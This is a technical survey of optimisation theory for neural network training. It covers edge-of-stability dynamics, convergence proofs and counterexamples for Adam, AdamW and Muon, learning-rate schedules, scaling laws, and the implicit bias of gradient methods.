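Several papers from 2026 model the oscillation directly or give the central flow stronger support. Regis and Chewi treat two consecutive parameter settings as the ends of a rod. The ends swap sides at each step, but the midpoint and the length change gradually, so differential equations can describe them. The midpoint moves along the average of the gradients at the two ends. On a quadratic, the rod shrinks if the curvature is below 2/η and grows if it is above.

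Regis and Chewi also work out a case where the growth stops. The loss 125w² − ¼w⁴ has a curvature of 250 at w = 0 and less on either side. With η = 0.01, the equations predict a stable rod that extends √50, or about 7.07, on each side of zero. As predicted, ordinary gradient descent from w = 1 moves away from zero and, after about nine steps, alternates between 7.07 and −7.07. The average curvature between these two points is 200.

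On three small networks, Rod Flow tracked gradient descent about as well as the central flow did. It did better on a convolutional network and somewhat worse on the other two. But Regis and Chewi started all the flows after the turbulent first phase at the edge of stability had ended.

*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models that phase with three equations, for the centre, the direction of oscillation and its size. The size grows at a rate proportional to S − 2/η. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness S of 202, that is about 2 per cent per step. None of the equations fixes the sharpness at the threshold 2/η. The sharpness first overshoots the threshold, because the oscillations take time to grow, and then larger oscillations bring it back down. Edge Flow reproduces this overshoot and the fading swings that follow. The central flow leaves out both because it fixes the sharpness at exactly 2/η.

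The overshoot is larger when there is less oscillation as the sharpness reaches the threshold. In the two-parameter example, y peaked at about 202 because x was 0.1 when y was 200. If x had been 10⁻⁸, y would have reached about 206. Marion found the same pattern in a small network trained on 400 images, where a larger minimum oscillation reduced both the overshoot and the spike in the loss. Computing the centre's path in finer steps also suppressed the spike without affecting self-stabilisation. Marion suggests that a little noise along the top eigenvector might stabilise large-scale training, but has not tested this on large networks.

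Berthier identifies a limit in which the central flow should be exact. Suppose the loss is g + εh, where g forms a steep valley and h slopes gently along its floor. As ε shrinks, three timescales separate. The jumps change sign at every step, and the cycles of sharpness and oscillation take on the order of 1/√ε steps. The drift along the valley, which is the central flow in the limit, takes on the order of 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, the three timescales are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 steps.

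The derivation matches terms of equal order in ε without bounding the remainder, so Berthier calls the results conjectures with strong supporting evidence. It also assumes that the sharpness stays at or below 2/η along the limiting path, which is a large part of what needs explaining. Berthier gives an example where this assumption fails. If nothing disturbs x, it becomes so small before the sharpness reaches 2/η that the sharpness rises far past this threshold before the oscillation is large enough to reduce it. The correction is then so large that the run diverges.

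Berthier's equations explain why the oscillation settles down in only some phases of training. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, an oscillation of constant size can exactly offset the rise in sharpness, as |x| = 1.41 does in the example. With two, the parameters still oscillate along only one line at any moment, and in general no fixed line and size can keep both eigenvalues at the threshold. The oscillation has to keep changing so that its average effect keeps them there. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10 images, the swings in sharpness faded until a second eigenvalue reached the threshold, then grew and persisted.

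Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both flows from one function of two parameter settings, which Litman had introduced earlier that year:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

The function's slopes are all zero exactly when a gradient step from w leads to w′ and a step from w′ leads back to w. Either the two settings are the same and descent has stopped, or descent alternates between them, as it does between 7.07 and −7.07. Rod Flow descends on this function in the midpoint of the two settings and ascends in half their difference. The central flow uses a quadratic approximation of the loss and treats the oscillation as whatever is needed to keep the sharpness within its limit. Rod Flow averages only over the jumps from side to side, while the central flow also averages over the slower cycles.

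The new derivation corrects an error in the original Rod Flow, where the rod's length depended partly on the average gradient and so mixed ordinary downhill movement with the oscillation. The corrected version uses only the difference between the gradients at the two ends. On a small network with η = 0.05, it stabilised when the sharpness first reached the threshold, whereas the original did not. The corrected version still needs a minimum rod length to get the timing right, because rounding errors in real training, around 10⁻⁸ in these experiments, sustain a slight oscillation.

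### Random batches

The discussion above assumes gradients computed on the full training set, but most networks are trained on random batches. The curvature then varies between batches, and the sharpness of the full loss no longer determines whether a run is stable. Suppose the loss on every batch is lowest at x = 0, with a curvature of 20 on half the batches and 280 on the other half. The full loss has a curvature of 150, so full-batch descent with η = 0.01 halves the error at each step. SGD multiplies the error by 0.8 on the low-curvature batches and by −1.8 on the high-curvature ones. Over a long run with equal numbers of each, the error grows by an average of 20 per cent per step, although the sharpness of the full loss is below the full-batch stability limit of 2/η = 200.

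In 2024, Andreyev and Beneventano described a regime of SGD training on neural networks that they call the edge of stochastic stability. Cohen, Damian and colleagues cite this work and earlier experiments by Jastrzębski and colleagues as evidence that SGD has dynamics similar to those of full-batch descent. But they leave a central flow for SGD as an open problem. Existing descriptions of SGD's average path apply only in limiting cases, such as a step size that tends to zero, and only once the loss is near zero. Researchers also commonly model SGD as gradient flow with added noise. When the batch is the whole training set, this model reduces to gradient flow, which does not describe training at the edge of stability.

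## What is proved about Adam, AdamW and Muon

Developers of large models rarely use plain SGD. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 with Adam, and that the developers of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used a variant, AdamW. Both methods rescale the gradient before each step, so the theorems about gradient descent do not cover them.

### Adam's two averages

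Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. If g_t is the batch gradient for one parameter at step t, the update is

- m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t
- v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²
- w_{t+1} = w_t − η·m_t/(√v_t + ε)

The first average, m, smooths out differences between batches. The second, v, averages the squared gradients, so √v measures how large recent gradients have been, whatever their sign. The settings β₁ and β₂ control how fast old gradients fade. With the usual defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, m covers roughly the last 10 steps and v the last 1,000. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters only early in a run.)

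If a parameter's gradient stays the same, m/√v approaches 1 or −1, and the parameter moves by about η per step whether the gradient is 0.001 or 1,000. If the gradient changes sign at every step, m stays small and the parameter hardly moves.

Adam's rescaling can change the objective. With β₁ = β₂ = 0, each parameter moves by η against the sign of its gradient. Suppose a model predicts the same number w for three examples whose answers are 0, 0 and 3. The average squared error is lowest at the mean, w = 1. But if each batch is one random example, two batches in three push w down whenever it is between 0 and 3. With shrinking steps, w settles at the median, 0, because the average step follows the slope of the average absolute error instead of the squared error. A β₂ close to 1 reduces the problem, because v barely changes between batches and Adam divides their gradients by nearly the same number.

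### A convex problem where Adam ends at the worst point

Kingma and Ba introduced Adam in 2014 and claimed to prove that it converges. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found an error in the proof and constructed a counterexample. In the counterexample, a single parameter x must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx on one step in every three and −x on the other two, for some constant C greater than 2. With C = 3, the losses over three steps add up to x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1.

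The counterexample uses β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 for C = 3. After a few cycles, v repeats the same three values:

| Gradient | v | √v | Change in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | 2.86 | −1.05η |
| −1 | 1.72 | 1.31 | +0.76η |
| −1 | 1.07 | 1.04 | +0.97η |

Each cycle therefore moves x up by about 0.68η. With η = 0.01, a run that starts at the best point, −1, reaches the worst point, +1, after about 880 steps. Plain gradient descent would move x down by η per cycle. Shrinking the steps like 1/√t does not help Adam, because the upward and downward moves shrink in the same proportion and the upward ones still add up to infinity.

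The large gradient raises v immediately, which shrinks its own step, but its contribution to v has mostly decayed by the time the small gradients arrive. Kingma and Ba assumed in their proof that √v divided by the step size never decreases. In the example, √v drops from 2.86 to 1.31 in one step.

With the default settings, Adam solves this problem, because v stays near 3.67 and each cycle moves x down by about 0.52η. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the defaults, there is a convex problem on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice. In the failing example above, it averages ⅔ per step. Their construction uses one slope of C followed by C − 1 slopes of −1. Heilman and Mohanty estimate that for β₂ close to 1, C must be of the order of 1/ln(1/β₂),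 which is about 1,000 for β₂ = 0.999.

Heilman and Mohanty removed the condition on β₁ and the need for huge slopes. For every fixed β₁ and β₂, Adam fails on the three-step cycle if C is slightly above 2. It also fails when the same slopes come in a random order. However, their formulas imply that for this to happen with the default settings, C must be below about 2.00005, and the average regret, 2(C − 2)/3, is then less than 0.00004. With GPT-3's settings of 0.9 and 0.95, C can be as high as about 2.003, with an average regret of just under 0.002. No fixed settings are safe on every problem, but Adam's average regret on this family of examples is small at the settings people use.

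### Changing the algorithm, or choosing the settings later

Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example, √v then stays at 2.86, and the three changes in x are −1.05η, +0.35η and +0.35η, so x moves towards −1. They proved that AMSGrad's average regret goes to zero on convex problems if the gradients and the region are bounded and β₁ decreases during the run.

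That proof also had a flaw. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, showed that it treats unequal settings as equal, and gave a corrected proof. The guarantee also depends on convexity. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex problem where AMSGrad converges to a local maximum. AMSGrad has not replaced Adam in practice. One drawback is that a single unusually large gradient can keep all later steps small, because the maximum never falls.

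Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, pointed out that the counterexample of Reddi and colleagues fixes β₁ and β₂ before choosing a problem on which Adam fails to converge, whereas practitioners tune them for a given problem. For a fixed number of batches n and fixed bounds on the smoothness and the gradient noise, Zhang and colleagues proved that unmodified Adam converges to a neighbourhood of the stationary points if β₂ is above a threshold and β₁ < √β₂.

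The bound on the gradient has one term that falls like log T/√T over T steps and another that remains no matter how long training runs. The second term disappears if every batch has a zero gradient wherever the full gradient is zero, as can happen when a network fits all its examples. Otherwise Adam can settle away from the minimum even with shrinking steps, as it did when w settled at the median. Steffen Dereich and colleagues, cited by Heilman and Mohanty, proved that for certain random quadratic losses Adam converges to the true minimum if and only if the data distribution is symmetric.

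The extended version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows that the remaining error shrinks to zero as β₂ approaches 1. When each step draws one of n batches at random, the result requires 1 − β₂ to be at most a constant times (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵. If the constant were 1, the default settings would meet this condition with three batches but not with four, and 10,000 batches would require β₂ to be within 10⁻²⁰ of 1. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this threshold is tight, so Adam may still converge when the condition is not met.

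The theorem is more useful for deciding whether to raise or lower β₂. It implies that β₂ should be larger when the batches are smaller and therefore more numerous. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, where the best β₂ was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048.

They also argue that a large β₂ is necessary, because for small β₂ the same class of problems contains one where Adam's parameters go to infinity. Heilman and Mohanty object that the function in this proof has a jump unless one of its constants equals 1, and that the proof seems to omit some settings it should cover. They suggest a different function that should restore the result.

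None of these convergence theorems guarantees that training a neural network reaches a global minimum. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that both Adam and SGD can fail to reach one when training deep networks with ReLUs.

### The constraint in AdamW

With Adam, adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss no longer amounts to plain weight decay. The penalty's gradient passes through the division by √v, so parameters with large gradients shrink less. AdamW applies the decay separately:

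w_{t+1} = w_t − η·m_t/√v_t − ηλw_t.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, asked what this minimises. If w converges, the last two terms must cancel on average. Under their conditions, the long-run average of m/√v lies between −1 and 1, so the limit of each weight is at most 1/λ in absolute value. If a weight's gradient is nonzero at the limit, m/√v approaches 1 or −1, which puts the weight exactly at the bound. A weight whose limit is strictly inside the bound must therefore have zero gradient there.

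These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimising the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. They correspond to a zero gradient in an unconstrained problem. If the loss is convex, any point that satisfies them minimises the loss within those bounds.

The loss (w − 3)² shows how weight decay in AdamW differs from a penalty. With λ = 0.1, the bound is 10, so AdamW can reach w = 3, whereas the penalty moves the minimum to 2.86. With λ = 1, AdamW stops at the bound, w = 1, and the penalised minimum is at 2. Weight decay in AdamW therefore changes the optimum only if the minimum of the loss lies outside the bound.

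The theorem assumes full-batch gradients, β₁ ≤ β₂ and step sizes that never increase but have an infinite sum. It describes where AdamW converges but assumes, rather than proves, that it does. Xie and Li tested the bound by training a small two-layer transformer on full batches of text for 12,800 steps. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the largest weight stayed within 1/λ or came down to it. With the default β₂ of 0.999 it did not, because the bound on the average update takes effect too slowly relative to the weight decay.

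Gradient noise weakens the account further. If a gradient's random variation is ten times its mean, √v is about ten times the average of m, and the average Adam step, before weight decay, is only about a tenth of its full size. Weight decay then stops the weight at about 0.1/λ, well inside the bound, even though its average gradient is not zero. Xie and Li therefore expect weights not to reach the bound when gradients are very noisy.

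Weights can also take a long time to approach the bound. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used λ = 0.1, which gives a bound of 10. At a step size of 0.0003, the amount by which a weight exceeds 10 would take up to about 23,000 steps to halve.

### The matching result for Muon

Muon is a newer method that treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. Muon averages the gradients as Adam does, then replaces every non-zero singular value of the averaged matrix with 1. For example, if the average stretches one direction by 100 and another by 0.01, the update stretches both by 1.

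Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved that Muon with separate weight decay minimises the loss subject to a bound of 1/λ on each matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. This constraint differs from AdamW's. With λ = 0.1, a 100 by 100 matrix whose entries are all 10 satisfies AdamW's bound, but its spectral norm is 1,000, which is 100 times Muon's bound.

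Each step multiplies any excess over the bound by at most 1 − ηλ, and a matrix within the bound stays within it. The training loss can still rise between steps. Chen and colleagues prove convergence using a quantity that combines the loss with a term that depends on the averaged gradient and the weights. In their illustration, this quantity falls steadily once the weights are within the bound, while the loss goes up and down. So a version of the second claim holds for this quantity, but not for the loss itself.

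Unlike Xie and Li, Chen and colleagues do not assume that the run converges, but they do assume a global smoothness constant, which neural networks generally lack. With random batches, their measure of distance from a KKT point after T steps is bounded by a term that falls like 1/√T plus a noise term that falls only as the batches grow. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise term.

Heilman and Mohanty extend their three-step counterexample to AdamW and Muon. When the parameter x is a single number, Muon's update depends only on the sign of m. With slopes of 2.01, −1 and −1 and β₁ = 0.9, m is positive once and negative twice in each cycle. Without weight decay, x therefore moves up by η per cycle, away from the best point.

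### How RMSProp moves towards lower curvature

RMSProp is Adam with β₁ = 0, so it doesn't average gradients but still divides by √v. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* applies the averaging method from the previous section to RMSProp. The analysis starts with a simplified version that keeps one average ν of the squared gradient norm for the whole network, so every parameter has the same effective step size, η/√ν.

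As in gradient descent, a step size above 2/S, where S is the sharpness, starts an oscillation that lowers the sharpness. Here the oscillation also makes the gradients larger, which raises ν and shortens the steps. The two effects together keep the effective step size at 2/S on average, the largest stable value. The central flow is then

dw/dt = −(2/S)[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is again the average squared size of the oscillation.

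The learning rate η no longer sets the speed directly and appears only in σ². If β₂ = 0, for example, every step has length η, so the parameters jump between about −η/2 and η/2, and σ² is about η²/4. A larger η therefore strengthens the push towards lower sharpness. This can slow progress at first, but it leads to regions where longer steps are stable. If the sharpness falls from 400 to 100, the effective step size rises from 0.005 to 0.02.

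An experiment with the flow supports this explanation. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the sharpness term but kept the step size at 2/S, the loss fell faster at first and more slowly later, because the parameters entered sharper regions where only short steps were stable. They call the effect "acceleration via regularization".

Full RMSProp gives each parameter its own step size. According to the central-flow analysis, the oscillations set these step sizes to the solution of a convex problem that involves the Hessian, although the algorithm computes only gradients. The predicted path closely matched RMSProp's on an image network. But the derivation, like the one for gradient descent, is informal and covers only full-batch training, and it leaves out Adam's gradient averaging. The flow for simplified RMSProp is not a gradient flow and, unlike the central flow for gradient descent,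 does not directly provide a quantity that must decrease.

### Schedules and compute budgets

Pre-training, the long first stage of training a language model, ends when the developers have used the compute set aside for it, whether or not the run is near a stationary point. They usually choose the step sizes to suit the planned number of steps. The common cosine schedule, for example, lowers the step size along half a cosine wave, and the developers of GPT-3 and Llama 2 lowered it to 10 per cent of its peak. A small final update therefore does not show that the gradient is near zero, since it may reflect a small step size.

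*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares the cosine schedule with warmup-stable-decay, which holds the step size constant and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown. The comparison uses a bound for SGD on convex losses that may have kinks. This bound covers the loss at the last step, while many such bounds cover the best or average loss along the way.

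Let D be the distance from the starting point to the minimum and G a bound on the size of the gradients. With the best constant step size, the excess loss after T steps is at most

(DG/√T)·√(1 + H), where H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/(T − 1).

H grows like the logarithm of T. The square root is about 3.6 at 100,000 steps and about 3.9 at a million. If the step size instead falls to zero over the last fifth of the run, the corresponding factor levels off at about 2.7 as the run gets longer, so the bound accounts for the benefit of a cooldown.

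The bound also reproduces the shape of real loss curves, including the sudden drop during the cooldown seen in a 210-million-parameter language model trained with AdamW. It predicts that the best peak step size for cosine is about twice that for warmup-stable-decay, and that both should fall in proportion to 1/√T as planned runs get longer. Both predictions agree with earlier experiments. Schaipp and colleagues used the bound to choose step sizes for continued training of models with 124 and 210 million parameters, and got noticeably better results than with the old step size.

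The agreement is striking because the theorem assumes a convex loss and SGD, while these runs used AdamW on a non-convex loss. The comparison is mainly about shape, since the simulated bound sets D and G to 1 instead of measuring them. When Schaipp and colleagues let the assumed gradient sizes shrink towards zero, the sudden drop in the bound was no longer clearly visible. The bound models these runs well but does not guarantee their final loss.

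### Why a scaling law is not a guarantee

Developers also forecast the final loss with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of smaller runs. Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute end at losses of 4.00, 3.59 and 3.26. The formula 2 + 2C^(−0.1), where C is the compute, fits all three and predicts a loss of 2.80 at 10,000 units.

Such experiments take fewer training steps with the constant schedule. Cosine runs of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 steps take 70,000 steps in total, because each length needs its own schedule. With warmup-stable-decay and a cooldown over the last fifth of each run, the three runs can share their constant part, which reduces the total to 46,000.

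A scaling law can be far more accurate than a convergence bound, but its forecast is not proved from any assumptions. A second formula, 2.5 + 1.5C^(−0.147), matches the same three results to within about 0.02 but predicts 2.89 at 10,000 units instead of 2.80. The small runs barely distinguish the two formulas, and no theorem guarantees that the large run will follow either. Changing the data, the network or the step sizes can make both predictions wrong. Even a correct forecast gives only the value of the loss, so it doesn't show whether the run stopped at a minimum or ran out of compute before reaching one.

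## Which of many equally good solutions training picks

Many parameter settings have near-zero training loss, so proving the third claim, that training ends at an optimum, would not establish which of them training reaches. That depends on the training procedure. A procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same training loss is called its implicit bias.

### The closest fit in linear regression

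The preference follows from the form of the gradient for a linear model that predicts ⟨w, x⟩ and is trained on the squared error. Let w₀ be the starting point, w* the solution that gradient descent reaches, and v any other solution that fits every example.

1. The gradient on example i is 2(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)xᵢ, a multiple of the input xᵢ. Every step therefore adds a combination of training inputs to w, so w* − w₀ is such a combination too.
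2. Since v and w* make the same prediction on every training input, v − w* is at right angles to all of these inputs, and so to w* − w₀.
3. By Pythagoras, ‖v − w₀‖² = ‖v − w*‖² + ‖w* − w₀‖², so v is further from the start than w*.

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with target 5. Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it. From (0, 0), gradient descent moves in the direction (1, 2) and ends at (1, 2). From (3, 0), where the prediction is 3, it adds 0.4 times the input and ends at (3.4, 0.8). Both solutions have zero loss, but for the new input (2, 1) the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 7.6.

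A run that starts at zero therefore finds the smallest-norm solution that fits the data, although the loss has no term for the norm. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) notes that momentum and random batches do not change this. The argument also applies approximately to lazy networks.

### The widest margin in classification

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the model's output, with its sign reversed for examples of the negative class. When the model classifies an example correctly, u is positive, and the loss approaches zero as u grows but never reaches it. Data are called separable if a linear model can classify every training example correctly. Doubling that model's weights doubles every u and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise the loss, and the weights grow without limit during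 training. Only their direction affects the predicted class, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the limiting direction as the meaningful outcome of training.

Soudry and colleagues proved that, with a small enough fixed step size, this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Unlike in regression, the limit does not depend on the starting point.

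This happens because the loss is close to e^(−u) for large u, which makes each example's pull on the weights proportional to e^(−u). An example with u = 10 pulls about 148 times as hard as one of similar size with u = 15. When the weights double, the values become 20 and 30, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary still affect the direction of the weights.

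A case with an exact solution shows how slow this is. Take two examples of the positive class, (1, 0) and (0, 2), with the loss e^(−u) and continuous descent from zero. The total loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), and descent gives w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½log(1 + 4t). The ratio w₂/w₁ tends to ½, where both examples are 0.89 from the boundary. With equal weights, the nearer example would be only 0.71 from it. The ratio is 0.65 at t = 100, 0.55 at t = one million and 0.525 at t = one trillion. By t = one million, the loss has already fallen to about 0.00000125.

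For almost all separable datasets, the distance between the current direction and its limit shrinks like 1/log t. Up to a constant, the distance is about 0.07 after a million steps and half that after a trillion. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) improved the rate to log(t)/√t for the exponential loss by using larger steps as the gradient vanishes. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) reports a later proof of a 1/t rate, also with aggressive step sizes.

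The limit also depends on the shape of the loss. Nacson and colleagues showed that losses with heavier tails need not lead to the maximum margin. If the loss in the example fell like 1/u instead of e^(−u), w₂/w₁ would settle at about 0.79.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, although their main theorem does not cover such networks. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. On held-out images, the loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the error rate fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. Growing weights can explain the rise in loss, because they increase the loss on images that the network still misclassifies. Stopping training when the held-out loss began to rise would have produced a less accurate classifier.

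### Margins in networks with several layers

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the margin result to networks where multiplying all parameters by a positive c multiplies the output by cᵏ for some fixed k. A ReLU network with k layers has this property if it has no bias terms. Their normalised margin is the smallest u in the training set divided by ‖θ‖ᵏ, which stays the same when all the parameters grow in proportion.

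Their theorem applies once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, under continuous descent, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls. Any limiting direction of the parameters satisfies the KKT conditions, mentioned earlier in connection with AdamW, for the problem of minimising ‖θ‖ while keeping every u at or above 1, which is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. For gradient descent with discrete steps, the theorem requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLUs.

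The KKT conditions are necessary for an optimum but do not guarantee one. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two ReLU neurons and two inputs of the positive class, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼). Suppose the first neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight, and the second starts active on neither. The second neuron never changes because its gradient is zero. Scaled so that u = 1 on both inputs, the limit has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2 for the first neuron and zeros for the second, giving a squared norm of 8.

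If each neuron handled one input instead, a squared norm of about 3.9 would be enough. The limit is not even a local optimum, because tilting the first neuron slightly and giving the second a small share of one input lowers the norm. If the neurons' input weights start in random directions and their output weights have random signs, about 0.6 per cent of starts lead to this failure. Vardi and colleagues show that the norm of the limit can exceed the optimum by any factor if the two inputs point in nearly opposite directions.

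They also proved that this failure cannot occur in a linear network whose layers are fully connected. However many layers it has, its limiting direction solves the margin problem globally. For a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, they proved that the limit is at least a local optimum if no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training example.

### How Adam changes the preferred solution

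Because Adam rescales the gradient, its steps need not be combinations of the training inputs. In the regression example, the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2). Adam's rescaling removes the factor of 2 between the components, so both parameters move by equal amounts (ignoring ε). From (0, 0), Adam with small steps ends near (1.67, 1.67). Among the solutions that fit, this one keeps the largest weight as small as possible, while gradient descent's solution, (1, 2), has the smallest norm. For the new input (2, 1), Adam's solution predicts 5 and gradient descent's predicts 4. Which prediction is better depends on the rule that produced the data.

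The margin can change too. In the example with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), Adam with β₁ = β₂ = 0 increases both weights by η at every step, so w₂/w₁ tends to 1 instead of ½. The nearest example is then 0.71 from the boundary instead of 0.89. Soudry and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a small two-dimensional dataset and found that Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million passes, although it classified every training example correctly. They cite later work showing that for AdaGrad, an older method that also rescales gradients, the limiting direction can depend on the starting point and the step size. (AdamW's bound on the weights restricts the choice further.)

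### Whether training minimises the loss plus a penalty

For linear models, the textbook view of training as minimisation still holds if one adds a penalty to the loss. Minimising the loss plus λ‖w‖² and letting λ shrink to zero gives the minimum-norm solution in regression and the maximum-margin direction in separable classification.

In 2021, David Barrett and Benoit Dherin proposed implicit gradient regularisation, a penalty that applies to any smooth loss. They derived it by comparing one gradient descent step of size η with gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L, run for time η.

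1. The step changes w by −η∇L.
2. The flow changes w by −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, up to terms of order η³, because the gradient changes along the way. H is the Hessian.
3. To cancel the extra term, the flow needs a penalty whose gradient is ½ηH∇L. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, this penalty is (η/4)‖∇L‖².

Gradient descent thus approximately follows the gradient flow on L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². The penalty term, (η/4)‖∇L‖², is zero at every stationary point, so it does not distinguish between solutions that fit perfectly. It can affect which solution training reaches only by changing the path.

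The two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² shows this effect. Gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² fixed, but each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − 4η²(w₁w₂ − 1)². The penalty gives the same factor to order η². Starting from (2, 1) with η = 0.1, gradient descent reduces w₁² − w₂² from 3 to about 2.88 and ends at a solution with sharpness 7.0, compared with 7.2 for gradient flow.

The approximation requires small steps. On the quadratic ½Sx², a step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS, and the corrected flow multiplies it by e^(−ηS − η²S²/2). At ηS = 0.1, both factors are about 0.900. At ηS = 2, the edge of stability, the true factor is −1 and the flow's is 0.018, so the flow predicts rapid convergence while gradient descent alternates between x and −x. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that the correction also fails for networks at the edge of stability. Their central flow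 contains a term that lowers the sharpness, but the term's strength changes along the path, so it is not equivalent to a fixed penalty.

Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen gave a different kind of counterexample in 2020. A two-by-two table has 1 at the top right, 1 at the bottom left and 0 at the bottom right, and the task is to fill in the top-left entry, z. The model is a product of matrices, as in Arora's experiments on matrix completion. Under gradient flow from a balanced start, the determinant of this product cannot change sign. Every table that fits exactly has determinant z × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, so training never reaches an exact fit from the roughly half of random starts where the determinant is positive.

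From those starts, the loss can approach zero only if z grows without limit. If the two entries that should be 1 are close to 1, a positive determinant requires z to be above about 10 when the bottom-right entry is 0.1, and above about 1,000 when it is 0.001. Every norm of the table therefore goes to infinity, although z = 0 would fit the data with a small norm, so minimising a norm cannot explain this outcome, whichever norm is chosen.

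Razin and Cohen suggested that rank is a better guide than norms to which solution training picks. A table has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and the table in the counterexample gets ever closer to rank one as its norms grow. The counterexample shows that training does not always minimise a norm of the table, but it leaves open whether training minimises some other measure of complexity.

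### Whether most fitting networks are alike

Perhaps the optimiser's preference matters little, because most parameter settings that fit the training data also do well on new data. This idea became known as the volume hypothesis, because it means that good solutions fill most of the volume of the settings that fit. Chris Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves almost like a random draw from the networks that fit the data. In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested the idea by drawing random weights until a network fitted the training data. They reported that such networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent.

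In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found flaws in Chiang and colleagues' experimental method. In their own experiments, guessing did worse than gradient descent, and widening the network improved only gradient descent. But guessing is feasible only for tiny datasets, because even with 32 examples and two classes, if each answer were a coin flip, only about one guess in four billion would fit them all.

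Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that both sides can be right, depending on the shape of the network. They studied products of matrices that have to recover a low-rank table from a few measurements. As the matrices get wider, the entries of a random product become nearly independent, so guessing does no better on the unmeasured part of the table than a random draw that ignores the data. As the number of matrices, d, grows, with suitable scaling, a random product comes close to rank one. If the true table also has rank one, guessing recovers it with a failure probability that falls like 1/d.

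Earlier theorems guarantee that gradient descent does well in some of the wide cases, so the optimiser matters there. The width theorem holds the accepted training loss fixed as width grows and excludes ReLUs. The experiments used five-by-five tables.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used the Wang–Landau algorithm to study larger datasets without having to guess a solution at random. The algorithm takes a random walk through the parameter settings and increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has visited often. How strongly it must avoid each combination to visit all of them equally often shows how common that combination is. The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, and learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The table compares the results for the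 smallest network with those of full-batch training by an Adam-based method.

| Dataset | Training examples | Most common test accuracy among fitting networks | Test accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

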